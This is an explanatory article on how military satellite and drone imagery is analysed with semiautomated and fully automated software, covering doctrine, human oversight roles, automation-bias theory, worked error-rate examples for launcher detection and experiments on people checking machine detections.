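# Semiautomated and fully automated analysis of military imagery

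## How military imagery is analyzed and where people take part

Military imagery analysis turns pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones into information that commanders and governments can use. An analyst might count the tanks in a depot, report that a bridge is down, or work out the coordinates of a radar. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) does much of this work, alongside analysts in the armed services. The wider field is called geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017) uses the term for imagery, the intelligence that analysts draw from it, and other data tied to a location.

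Sensors collect far more imagery than people can examine. *Data Mayhem Versus Nimble Information* (Morales, 2017), a research paper by an Air Force officer, estimates that one flight of a Global Hawk, a large US reconnaissance drone, can produce tens of thousands of files. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public account of its programs, says the amount of data could triple within five to ten years. Software therefore does some of the analysis. It can draw a box around each aircraft in an image for an analyst to check, or it can count the aircraft and send the number on without anyone checking it. People often call both methods "automated", although they fail in different ways.

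Attempts to hand some of the work to computers began in the Cold War. The US National Photographic Interpretation Center, whose photo interpreters found the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, also explored early computer methods for handling its satellite film, according to Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*. The target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s looked for particular features in an image and could fail when the weather, lighting or terrain changed. One American program of the 1990s was designed for semiautomated analysis of radar imagery. Deep learning improved the prospects because a neural network learns which features are useful from large numbers of labeled examples. By 2017 the best programs mislabeled fewer than 3 percent of the everyday photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, though Trajectory Magazine's *Actionable Automation* (2018) cautioned that satellite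 pictures are harder because they are taken from overhead and labeled examples are scarce. The Pentagon began Maven, its program for detecting objects in imagery with AI, in 2017. Adoption since then has been uneven. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA who wants faster adoption, judged in January 2026 that American organizations still relied heavily on manual analysis. In July 2026 NGA asked companies for AI that could detect changes across the whole world, according to Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*.

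### From tasking to dissemination

Armed forces describe their work with imagery as a series of steps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) lists five: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate.

Tasking starts with a question, and staff first look for an existing image that answers it. If they find none, they request a new one. In the US system, the request goes into one queue for satellites or another for aircraft. Collection managers decide which requests come first. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes their job as making sure that sensors are used to answer the questions that matter to the operation. These human decisions affect which images are available for analysis.

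Collection produces four main kinds of imagery:

- Optical images record reflected light and need daylight and a clear sky.
- Infrared images record heat, so they can show a warm engine at night.
- Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio waves and builds a picture from the echoes, through cloud and darkness.
- Full-motion video, mostly from drones, follows a place or a vehicle continuously.

Radar images don't look much like photographs, and reading them takes special training. Morales describes a radar image of a fence in California in which only an expert can tell the fence posts from building foundations, or a wooden post from a metal one.

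Processing turns the sensor's raw data into something usable, such as a picture with a time and coordinates attached. The Joint Chiefs' manual allows for "automated, semi-automated, and manual procedures" for this step. Computers have done most of this work for decades, and radar data always needs a computer to turn it into a picture.

Exploitation is the stage at which people or software determine what an image shows. US doctrine divides it into three phases. The first answers urgent questions within 24 hours, and sometimes within moments. The second takes one to seven days and draws on several missions and sources. The third has no time limit and produces detailed studies. The case for removing people is strongest in the first phase, where minutes count, but that is also when users have the least time to discover that a report is wrong.

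Dissemination gets the results to the people who need them. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes between manual, digital and automated dissemination. In manual dissemination, people talk or write to each other; in digital dissemination, they send material over a network; and in automated dissemination, computers transmit, publish and raise alerts "without human interaction".

The five links do not always follow in order. A drone crew may begin exploiting video while the drone is still collecting it, and a finding often leads to new collection. In cueing, software directs a person or another sensor to a place worth examining. For example, a radar that detects vehicles leaving a wood can cue a drone with a video camera to identify them.

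### The steps of exploitation

Exploitation is itself a series of steps, and most of the argument about automation concerns these:

- Search: go over an image or an area systematically for things of interest.
- Detect: establish that something is there, or that nothing is.
- Classify: say what kind of thing it is, such as a fighter aircraft and not a transport. British doctrine calls this "recognise".
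- Identify: settle the exact type, and whether it is friendly or hostile.
- Locate and measure: give its coordinates and dimensions.
- Compare: set the image beside earlier ones of the same place to find what has changed.
- Interpret: say what the objects and changes mean.
- Review: have a second person check the work.
- Release: approve the result for others to use.

How far down the list an analyst has to go depends on the purpose. Pierson notes that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for general analysis, but in targeting, the difference between a T-72 and a T-90, two Russian models, can matter legally as well as militarily. Telling the two tanks apart also requires better training data, which goes out of date as an adversary modifies its equipment.

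UK Ministry of Defence doctrine divides exploitation into entity extraction and contextual analysis. Entity extraction means finding and naming what the sensor shows and giving a level of confidence. Contextual analysis adds what a knowledgeable person can infer. In the doctrine's example, an operator sees a tank moving south, knows that friendly troops are a kilometer south of it, and concludes that it is advancing on them and within range.

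In *Human-On-The-Loop* (2020), Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, most of them NGA staff, made a similar distinction and expected it to last: "we can automate the 'GEO' but we cannot automate the 'INT.'" They thought software could say where objects are, but the meaning would depend on context that only people bring. The British doctrine is less definite about this limit. It predicts that machines will spot unusual patterns across many sources and offer basic insight, such as a warning that a moving target will soon be in weapons range. Software would then handle most of the tank example, provided that somebody had entered the position of the friendly troops correctly.

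Arthur and colleagues had another worry, which applies wherever the line is drawn. Analysts learn the faint signs of activity at a site by looking at many pictures of it, and those who see fewer pictures will become less sensitive to those signs. Trajectory Magazine reported in 2018, however, that NGA planned to automate routine tasks, including image search, and to "augment" complex ones with machine support. People in the field have long disagreed about whether search is a chore or part of how analysts come to understand a place, and this disagreement is relevant to every design that takes search away from analysts.

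### Semiautomated and fully automated steps

The terms "semiautomated" and "fully automated" apply to single steps. In a semiautomated step, software proposes a result and a person must accept, change or reject it. In a fully automated step, the result goes to the next machine or to the reader without a person examining it first. A human step is any point where a person must look, judge, correct or approve before the result moves on.

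Nearly every working system mixes these, so calling a whole system "automated" obscures where a person checked the work. For example, in June 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that some of the agency's reports now carried the words "machine-generated GEOINT" and that no human hands had touched them (Freedberg 2025, *‘No human hands’*, Breaking Defense). But the label also includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation or the dissemination. An analyst may therefore have interpreted the image in one such report before a computer sent it out, while nobody may have looked at the image in another. Whitworth said a person may need to check the model's work when a product is used for targeting, warning or the safety of navigation.

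A fully automated step still depends on people to train the software, although no one looks at the picture being analyzed. *Computer-on-Watch* (Angelides, 2019), a set of slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a program that distinguishes cars from similar objects in overhead pictures. Its training set held 90,963 examples, which would have taken more than 250 hours to label at ten seconds each.

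The older terms "aided target recognition" and "automatic target recognition" describe much the same division. In aided target recognition, software points out possible targets and an operator decides what they are, while in automatic target recognition the software makes that decision. The same detector can serve in either role, so readers cannot tell from its test score whether anyone will check its output.

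Automated steps also differ in whether a person must approve each result or can only intervene. In the first arrangement, which engineers often call "human in the loop", no result moves on until an analyst acts, so results wait while the analyst is busy or asleep. In the second, often called "human on the loop", results move on unless somebody stops them, so a busy or sleeping analyst lets everything through. By the definitions above, a step supervised in the second way is fully automated for every result that the supervisor does not open.

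Writers use the loop terms inconsistently. Arthur and colleagues use "humans-out-of-the-loop" for systems in which people "simply validate the results", which most engineers would call in the loop. They object that validation wastes an analyst's abilities, and they prefer a supervisory team in which people and machines each do what they do best. They leave open who would set the threshold for human intervention and how people would keep the authority to override a machine in real time.

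Morales proposes one way to set such a threshold. Each machine-made product would carry a confidence index, and each unit's standing procedures would specify which products a person must review. Morales argues that requiring human review of every product would defeat the purpose. Under this scheme, the same program would be semiautomated for low-confidence results and fully automated for high-confidence ones, and a unit could move the boundary by changing one number in its procedures. The scheme depends heavily on how well the confidence index predicts accuracy.

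### Counting aircraft at an airfield

A hypothetical example illustrates these differences. An intelligence staff wants to count the fighters parked at a foreign airfield each morning. There were six yesterday and there are twelve today, one of them half under a sunshade.

In the manual version, a collection manager orders the image. An analyst searches the runway, parking area and shelters, finds twelve aircraft, and recognizes them as fighters from their length and wing shape. The analyst marks their positions, compares the image with yesterday's, and notices fuel trucks next to four of the aircraft. The analyst reports twelve fighters, six more than yesterday, with some apparently preparing to fly. A second analyst checks the report and a supervisor releases it. Morales describes a similar process as ordinary in 2017, with people at every stage and the speed of the work depending on how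 many there were.

In semiautomated analysis, a detector marks objects in an image before an analyst reviews it. Suppose an image shows twelve fighters, one of them under a sunshade. The detector draws thirteen boxes labeled "fighter". Eleven are correct, one is around a decoy, and one is around a maintenance stand. The fighter under the sunshade has no box. The analyst deletes the two wrong boxes, but will find the twelfth fighter only by also searching the rest of the image, however carefully they check the boxes.

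In the fully automated version, the detector's count goes straight into a database. Another program compares it with the previous day's count and sends an alert that there are thirteen fighters, an increase of seven. Nobody removes the decoy from the count, and the alert doesn't mention the fuel trucks unless a designer set up the software to look for them.

| Step | Manual | Semiautomated | Fully automated |
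|---|---|---|---|
| Order the image | Collection manager | Collection manager | Collection manager |
| Process the data | Software | Software | Software |
| Search | Analyst | Software: human step gone | Software: human step gone |
| Detect | Analyst | Software proposes, analyst decides | Software: human step gone |
| Classify and identify | Analyst | Software proposes, analyst decides | Software: human step gone |
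| Locate and measure | Analyst | Software proposes, analyst decides | Software: human step gone |
| Compare with yesterday | Analyst | Software proposes, analyst decides | Software: human step gone |
| Interpret | Analyst | Analyst | Nobody: human step gone |
| Review | Second analyst | Second analyst | Nobody: human step gone |
| Release | Supervisor | Supervisor | Software: human step gone |

In the middle column, the search is fully automated, although the system's makers would call the system as a whole semiautomated. A designer can bring the analyst back into the search by requiring them to go over the whole image as well, but this loses much of the time saved.

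Designers can also choose how much of the software's working an analyst sees. Angelides shows a program that answers the question of how many cars are south of a large building. It finds the building, selects the area south of it, finds the cars there and counts them, and it can display the result of each stage. An analyst who doubts the answer, 23, can check whether the program picked the wrong building or counted a trailer as a car. An airfield counter built the same way would show the parking area it had found, then the aircraft, then the fighters among them. If it showed only the total, the analyst could not see what to correct.

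The example also illustrates the basic terms used to describe errors. A hit is a real object that the detector or the person finds; here there are eleven. A miss is a real object that goes unreported, like the aircraft under the sunshade. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there, like the boxes around the decoy and the maintenance stand. The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real objects found, here eleven of twelve, or 92 percent. Precision is the share of reported detections that are real, here eleven of thirteen, or 85 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty scenes wrongly reported as containing the object. It cannot be calculated from a single morning with aircraft on the ground; someone would have to run the detector on pictures of the airfield when it was empty. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports,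 or does not report, without adequate checking. It could lead the analyst to approve all thirteen boxes at a glance, or to assume that a place without a box has no aircraft.

The detector's total of thirteen was off by only one, even though it made three mistakes, because misses and false alarms partly cancel in a count. Staff who compare only totals could judge a detector to be good even when its individual boxes would be unsafe to use as a target list.

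### Flows that models govern

A person chose the airfield even in the fully automated version. A flow is AI-governed when models also determine what sensors collect, what people see and what the system discards.

Parts of such a flow exist or are planned. NGA describes a service that will continuously offer collection managers options for tasking satellites, based on standing needs, new events and the satellites' limits. Tasking is semiautomated as long as the managers choose among the options. The UK Ministry of Defence expects machines to go further, breaking an intelligence problem into parts and assigning suitable sensors to them. Pierson wants satellites to detect objects and filter images in orbit, so that they send less data to the ground and can keep working when an enemy disrupts communications.

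Filtering images on the satellite limits what people can check later. An analyst can go back to an image in which the airfield detector missed an aircraft, but if software on the satellite classifies the image as uninteresting and deletes it, no one on the ground can discover the mistake. Using a model to task the satellite has the same effect one stage earlier. A model that has detected six fighters at an airfield every day for a month might reasonably send the satellite elsewhere. If six more arrive that night, there will be no image or count of them for an analyst to check.

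A model's omissions should, however, be compared with current practice, in which people already leave some imagery unexamined. According to the British doctrine, most data collected under traditional methods goes unused or is deleted, often because it has no bearing on the request that prompted its collection. A model that ranked all of it might direct analysts to images that nobody would otherwise have opened. But people can look up the written requests and priorities that limit what is examined now, whereas it may be much harder to find out why a model passed over an airfield, unless its designers kept a record of what it skipped.

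## What theory predicts when a human step is removed

Engineers and psychologists studied what happens when a machine takes over part of a person's job long before software could recognize an aircraft in a picture. Most of their theory comes from cockpits, power stations and hospitals. It can predict the direction of an effect, and simple arithmetic can give its size for a given set of error rates, but those rates have to come from tests and experiments.

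### Stages and levels of automation

The widely used framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Most steps in imagery work fit these stages fairly easily.

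| Stage | Imagery steps | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Task, collect, search | Analyst scans the whole image | Software selects what the analyst sees |
| Analyze information | Detect, classify, identify, measure, compare, interpret | Analyst recognizes fighters by wing shape | Software labels and counts the fighters |
| Decide | Review, approve release | Supervisor reads the report and approves it | Software releases any result above a set confidence |
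| Act | Disseminate, update a database, cue a sensor | Analyst sends the report | Software sends an alert or redirects a satellite |

Analysis and decision are hard to separate in military work. An analyst who labels a vehicle a hostile missile launcher has nearly decided what will happen to it.

Sheridan developed a ten-level scale for the degree of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving anyone. "Human in the loop" usually means level 5 or below, and "human on the loop" means roughly level 6.

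Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished highlighting from filtering, both of which belong to the first stage. Highlighting software draws boxes on an image and leaves the rest visible, while filtering software shows the analyst only the parts it has selected. An analyst can therefore find an aircraft the software missed only if the software highlights, though vendors might describe both kinds as cueing tools.

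Designers using the framework first consider how automation will affect the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, then how reliable the machine is and what consequences its errors have. The framework is better for describing a design than for predicting its results. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with another human-factors researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations of real systems.

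### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervising a machine is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. She noticed that designers who thought operators were unreliable would automate whatever they could and leave the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little thought to supporting them. In imagery analysis, software might take over the clear pictures of parked aircraft and leave analysts with the half-hidden ones. Analysts would then miss the easy pictures that teach people what normal looks like.

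Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that knowledge. An analyst who checks a detector's boxes today may likewise have learned by searching whole images. Arthur and colleagues had much the same concern about analysts who see fewer images.

The person's remaining job is often to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited wartime and postwar research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

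Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organization installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Suppose software can find camouflaged vehicles from radar patterns too faint for people to see. An analyst can't tell from the same radar image whether a detection is correct, and would need other evidence, such as an infrared picture. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

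Some of this applies less to imagery, because a plant operator may have seconds to act on a fault, while an analyst can usually return to a stored image. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. A human check should therefore work better on a week-long study of a missile base than on an urgent report about a moving convoy.

Better software can make supervision harder. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a recent economic model with a similar result. As errors become rarer, reviewers spend more of their effort on correct outputs, and an employer must pay more to keep them vigilant. In the model, a rational manager may delay adopting better AI, use it without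 review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A commander faces the same choice, except that keeping reviewers vigilant takes more staff hours rather than higher pay.

### Which surveillance tasks suit automation

In *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, Sandia National Laboratories engineer Schaffner (2016) identified two traits of surveillance systems that can operate without people. One is that the sensor needs little guidance while it is collecting data. A fixed radio antenna that records the same frequencies all day needs much less guidance than a drone that may have to follow whichever car leaves a house.

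The other trait is a high "understanding-to-data ratio", or UDR, which Schaffner modeled on the signal-to-noise ratio in engineering. The ratio is high when people already understand a situation well enough that a small amount of specific data can answer the question. The clearest case is missile-defense radar, where the questions are few and precise and the setting is narrow. A few radar returns are enough to justify launching an interceptor, since very little else moves toward a base the way a missile does.

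Drone video has a low ratio. The camera produces perhaps 30 frames a second, over many kinds of terrain, and its users may want to know about almost any object or event. They often can't say in advance what they are looking for. Schaffner thought people were essential to such work because they can concentrate on the few details in the picture that matter. People also negotiate with the teams running other sensors when the evidence conflicts.

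Schaffner conceded that understanding is hard to define or measure, so the ratio can't be calculated and can only rank tasks roughly. His forecast was also too pessimistic. He wrote that AI could not begin to deal with open-ended observation for the foreseeable future, but software now recognizes many kinds of objects and activities in video.

His advice about design has held up better. He argued that to remove people from a system, designers must break broad goals into narrow questions and restrict the settings in which the system operates. "How many fighters are parked at this airfield?" is much better suited to automation than "What is the enemy preparing to do in this province?" But a system built to count fighters will not adapt when the important development is a line of fuel trucks. Some tasks fall between his two categories. Looking for one type of launcher across a whole country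 is a narrow question, but the settings include forests, towns and deserts, and an opponent who knows what the system is looking for can build decoys.

### A detector looking for 50 launchers

Rare objects create a problem that a detector's test score may not reveal. Suppose an agency divides the imagery of a region into 100,000 tiles, 50 of which contain a missile launcher. Its detector has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. These figures are invented, and real detectors' performance varies widely with the object and the scene.

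The detector flags 45 of the 50 launchers and about 1,000 of the 99,950 empty tiles (1 percent). It classifies about 99 percent of all tiles correctly, but only 45 of its roughly 1,045 reports are real, a precision of about 4 percent. A commander who acted on these reports would be wrong about 24 times out of 25.

This happens because launchers are rare. If the agency used the same detector on military bases where 5,000 of 100,000 tiles held a launcher, the detector would flag 4,500 tiles with launchers and 950 empty ones, a precision of 83 percent. A detector that works well around known bases can therefore produce mostly false reports in open countryside.

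Now suppose a person reviews every flagged tile and keeps 95 percent of the real launchers and 5 percent of the false alarms.

| | Detector alone | Detector and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers reported | 45 | about 43 |
| False reports | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | about 7 |
| Precision | 4% | 46% |
| Tiles a person looks at | 0 | about 1,045 |

The reviewer raises precision more than tenfold. At ten seconds a tile, the review takes just under three hours, compared with 278 hours for looking at all 100,000 tiles. This is the best argument for a semiautomated step. Still, more than half of the final reports are false. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, a second reviewer with the same error rates would need to look at only about 93 tiles and would raise precision to 94 percent, but two more launchers would be missed.

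The reviewer can't catch the five launchers that the detector missed, because the reviewer never sees those tiles. Spot checks would probably miss them too, since they are scattered among almost 99,000 unflagged tiles. An analyst who examined 1,000 of those tiles at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding any of them. A more practical test is to add images of known launchers to the stream and count how many the detector flags, although this measures only how well it detects launchers similar to those.

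### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

The table assumes that all false alarms are equally easy to reject. In practice, an object that sets off the detector, such as a logging truck with a long load, may look like a launcher to a person too. Seeing the detector's box might also make the reviewer more likely to accept the detection.

Nuclear engineers have a method for estimating this kind of dependence between one failure and the next. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes it. The method starts with *k*, the chance that a person will fail a task considered on its own. If the person failed the previous task, the chance rises to *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 when the failures are independent to 1 when the first guarantees the second. The method's intermediate values of *a* are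 0.05, 0.143 and 0.5. Applying them to the reviewer's 5 percent error on false alarms gives the following results.

| Dependence | False alarms the reviewer passes | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 46% |
| Low | 10% | 30% |
| Moderate | 19% | 19% |
| High | 53% | 8% |
| Complete | 100% | 4% |

When dependence is complete, the reviewer makes the results slightly worse, because they approve every false alarm and still reject two real launchers. The organization could truthfully say that a person had approved every report.

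Little evidence supports these levels. Yang and Park note that the original handbook gave no documented basis for the values, which engineers have used for more than four decades. Their own estimates, from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, ranged from 20 to 100 percent, and each rested on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The method also deals with successive human actions, not a person checking a machine. The table shows how quickly the value of review could fall, but someone would have to measure a real team to know which row applies to it.

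Shared weaknesses also matter when an analyst and a detector both search every tile. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modeled this for breast screening, in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the software and the reader miss cancers independently, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates. If the same cases are difficult for both, the chance is higher by an amount called the covariance.

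Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of the launchers and an analyst searching alone misses 20 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 2 percent. But suppose half the launchers are in the open, where the detector misses 2 percent and the analyst 4 percent, and half are under trees, where they miss 18 and 36 percent. The averages are unchanged, but the share that both miss rises to 3.3 percent. If the detector instead missed 18 percent in the open and 2 percent under trees, that share would be only 0.7 percent. An agency choosing between two detectors should therefore prefer the one that does well on images people find hard, even if its average score is somewhat lower.

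Strigini and colleagues also considered a reader who sees the machine's marks from the start. In their example, with invented but realistic figures, the reader and machine together miss 18.9 percent of cancers. Reducing the machine's misses on easy cases by 90 percent lowers this only to 18.7 percent, because the reader finds most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 percent. Even with a perfect machine, they would miss 16.6 percent, because the reader sometimes dismisses a cancer that the machine has correctly marked. These predictions assume that readers' behavior doesn't change as the machine improves, but the researchers warned that readers might become less attentive.

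### Errors along a chain

A detection usually passes through several more steps before anyone uses it. Software might find a vehicle, classify it, work out its coordinates, match it with an earlier image and write the report. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, all five will be right about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). A supplier could therefore report 95 percent accuracy for every component even though almost a quarter of the system's reports contain an error.

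Independence is again a strong assumption. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, called it unrealistic for backup systems that do the same job. In a chain, dependence can help, because errors that fall on the same images affect fewer reports. If all five steps fail on the same blurred images, 95 percent of the reports could still be entirely right. If no two steps ever fail on the same image, only 75 percent will be. But shared weaknesses also make a reviewer less likely to catch a detector's mistakes.

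The best place for a human check depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose a reviewer catches and corrects 80 percent of the errors made before the check, without introducing new ones. A check after the second step raises the share of correct reports from 77 to 84 percent. A check at the end raises it to 95 percent, because it covers all five steps. But a reviewer at the end may see only a finished sentence and a set of coordinates, and would then be unlikely to catch 80 percent of the errors. The advantage of late review holds only if the software keeps the image and the intermediate results and shows them to the reviewer, as Angelides's car-counting program can.

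### Setting the alert threshold

A detector gives each tile a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more launchers but produces more false alarms, and how many more of each depends on the detector. The figures below use the simplest model in signal detection theory, in which the scores of empty tiles and launcher tiles form two bell curves of equal width. They also assume that the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

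| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | about 6,000 | 13% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | about 1,000 | 46% |
| High | 35 | 15 | about 100 | 87% |

The low setting finds four more launchers than the middle setting and gives the reviewer about 5,000 more tiles to check. The high setting reduces the work to about an hour's worth of batches or less, but it misses 15 launchers that nobody will then look for.

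The reviewer's behavior will probably change. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, distinguish two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. Frequent false alarms weaken compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), while frequent misses weaken reliance. At the low threshold, more than 99 percent of the flagged tiles are empty, so a tired reviewer may start to reject tiles that contain real launchers too.

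A detector and reviewer together usually work best at a different threshold from the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached this conclusion by treating the person and the alarm as two noisy channels whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually tuned the alarm by itself, but Sorkin and Woods found that tuning it to suit the operator's workload could produce large gains.

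An agency that removes the reviewer should therefore also change the detector's threshold. In the launcher example, the reviewed system reports 43 of the 50 launchers with a precision of 46 percent. A detector working alone could match that precision only by raising its threshold until it found about 29 launchers, 14 fewer than the reviewed system. If the agency kept the old threshold, it would get about 950 extra false reports.

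### What else a person can contribute

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that policymakers who require a person in an automated process rarely explain what the person is for. They listed nine possible roles, the most obvious being to correct errors. Their example is a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. Other roles include stopping a system in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, bearing responsibility for it and slowing it down.

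In imagery analysis, a human step can supply at least seven things besides the rejection of false alarms:

- Context: an analyst may know that a convoy is taking part in an exercise announced last week, although nothing in the image shows it.
- Recognition of the unfamiliar: a detector trained on known launchers may ignore a new design or label it as a truck. A person can report an object that they cannot name.
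- Doubt about old source data: software that matches a building to a database entry will normally accept the entry. A person may notice that it is ten years old and that the building now has a different entrance and a new car park.
- Dissent: an analyst can refuse to approve a conclusion, record a disagreement or ask for another image.
- Accountability: someone can explain why the report went out and answer for it.
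- Corrected labels: each box that a reviewer deletes or changes can become an example for retraining the detector.
- Retained skill: people who regularly examine images will be better able to take over when the software fails or an enemy learns to deceive it.

Some of these benefits are easy to overestimate. Corrected labels come only from tiles that people see. A reviewer of the launcher detections would label about 1,000 false alarms and 45 launchers, but none of the five misses, so retraining could make the detector better at rejecting trucks without making it better at finding the launchers it overlooks. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) also describes how labelers miss a larger share of the objects they are looking for when those objects are rare, and how these misses can then enter the training data.

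Accountability can turn into misplaced blame. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship had a confusing new steering system, and the notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to building and installing a modified version of the same system over the next decade. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that many failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating that person. An imagery reviewer who has ten seconds for each tile and no access to the original image is in a similar position.

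To retain a skill, an organization needs new recruits as well as practice. MIT Sloan (2026), summarizing a working paper on the economics of advanced AI, warns that companies automating entry-level work may lose the supply of future experts who could check AI's output, although AI might also train those experts faster. Junior analysts have traditionally searched images, so an agency that automates all of that work will need another way to develop senior analysts.

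A human step provides these benefits only if its design allows them. Doubting a database entry takes time and a second source, and dissent requires the authority to hold up a report. A reviewer who can only press "accept" or "reject" will mostly filter false alarms.

### When removing the person helps

Fatigue is an argument against manual search as well as human monitoring. People's attention fails on tasks such as searching 100,000 tiles for 50 launchers. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that the surveillance problems operators encountered in the Second World War still exist in some form. A detector's hit rate does not fall at the end of a night shift, but fog or snow may reduce it.

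People are also inconsistent. Two analysts may disagree about the same tile, and one analyst may judge it differently on different days. Crootof and colleagues list treating similar cases alike among the strengths of algorithms. Consistency matters most in tracking change, because a rise in the number of vehicles at a depot means little if a stricter analyst did last month's count. But software repeats its mistakes just as consistently, so a single flaw can affect every image of a certain kind.

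A correct answer can come too late to be useful. Even at ten seconds a tile, one reviewer needs almost three hours for the 1,045 flagged tiles, and a mobile launcher may have driven away by then. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require an automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant if a reliable one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Missile defense also requires a response within seconds. Most imagery analysis allows more time, and staff can often reduce the delay by showing reviewers the most urgent tiles first.

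The simplest reason to remove a human step is that there are too many images for people to examine. When an image would otherwise go unexamined, a detector's unchecked result can still be useful, as long as its readers know that no one has checked it. It may be good enough for choosing where to send another satellite, when a false alarm would waste only one picture, but it would be far too unreliable to use as a list of targets.

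Adding a person doesn't always improve the outcome, either. Experiments with fact-checkers and radiologists produced disappointing results from human-AI collaboration, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025). In the launcher calculation, a second program with the same error rates as the human reviewer would raise precision by just as much and finish in seconds. If it used radar images instead of photographs, it might also share fewer of the first detector's mistakes. An agency that wants to keep a human reviewer needs evidence that people reject false alarms better than the available software does, or it needs to give the reviewer enough time and information to do something else.

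## Experiments on people who check machine detections

The launcher calculation used fixed error rates for the reviewer, regardless of how many tiles arrived or how good the detector was. Real reviewers adjust to the machine they are checking. They sometimes accept its mistakes, but in several experiments they more often rejected correct advice.

Most of this research used volunteers instead of analysts, and most of the machines were simulations with preset accuracy. The results are therefore mainly about people. Better detectors don't make these results obsolete, although a finding about an aid that is 60 percent accurate matters less once people stop using such aids.

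### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment, in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned to look for three features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) and practiced on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

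People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often after AI advice, about 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognize its limits.

Much of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to a second opinion, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a trained analyst would behave. Participants who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice only 18 percent of the time.

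Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer about one of the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from what was visible.

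| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all disagreements | 44.4% | 45.1% |
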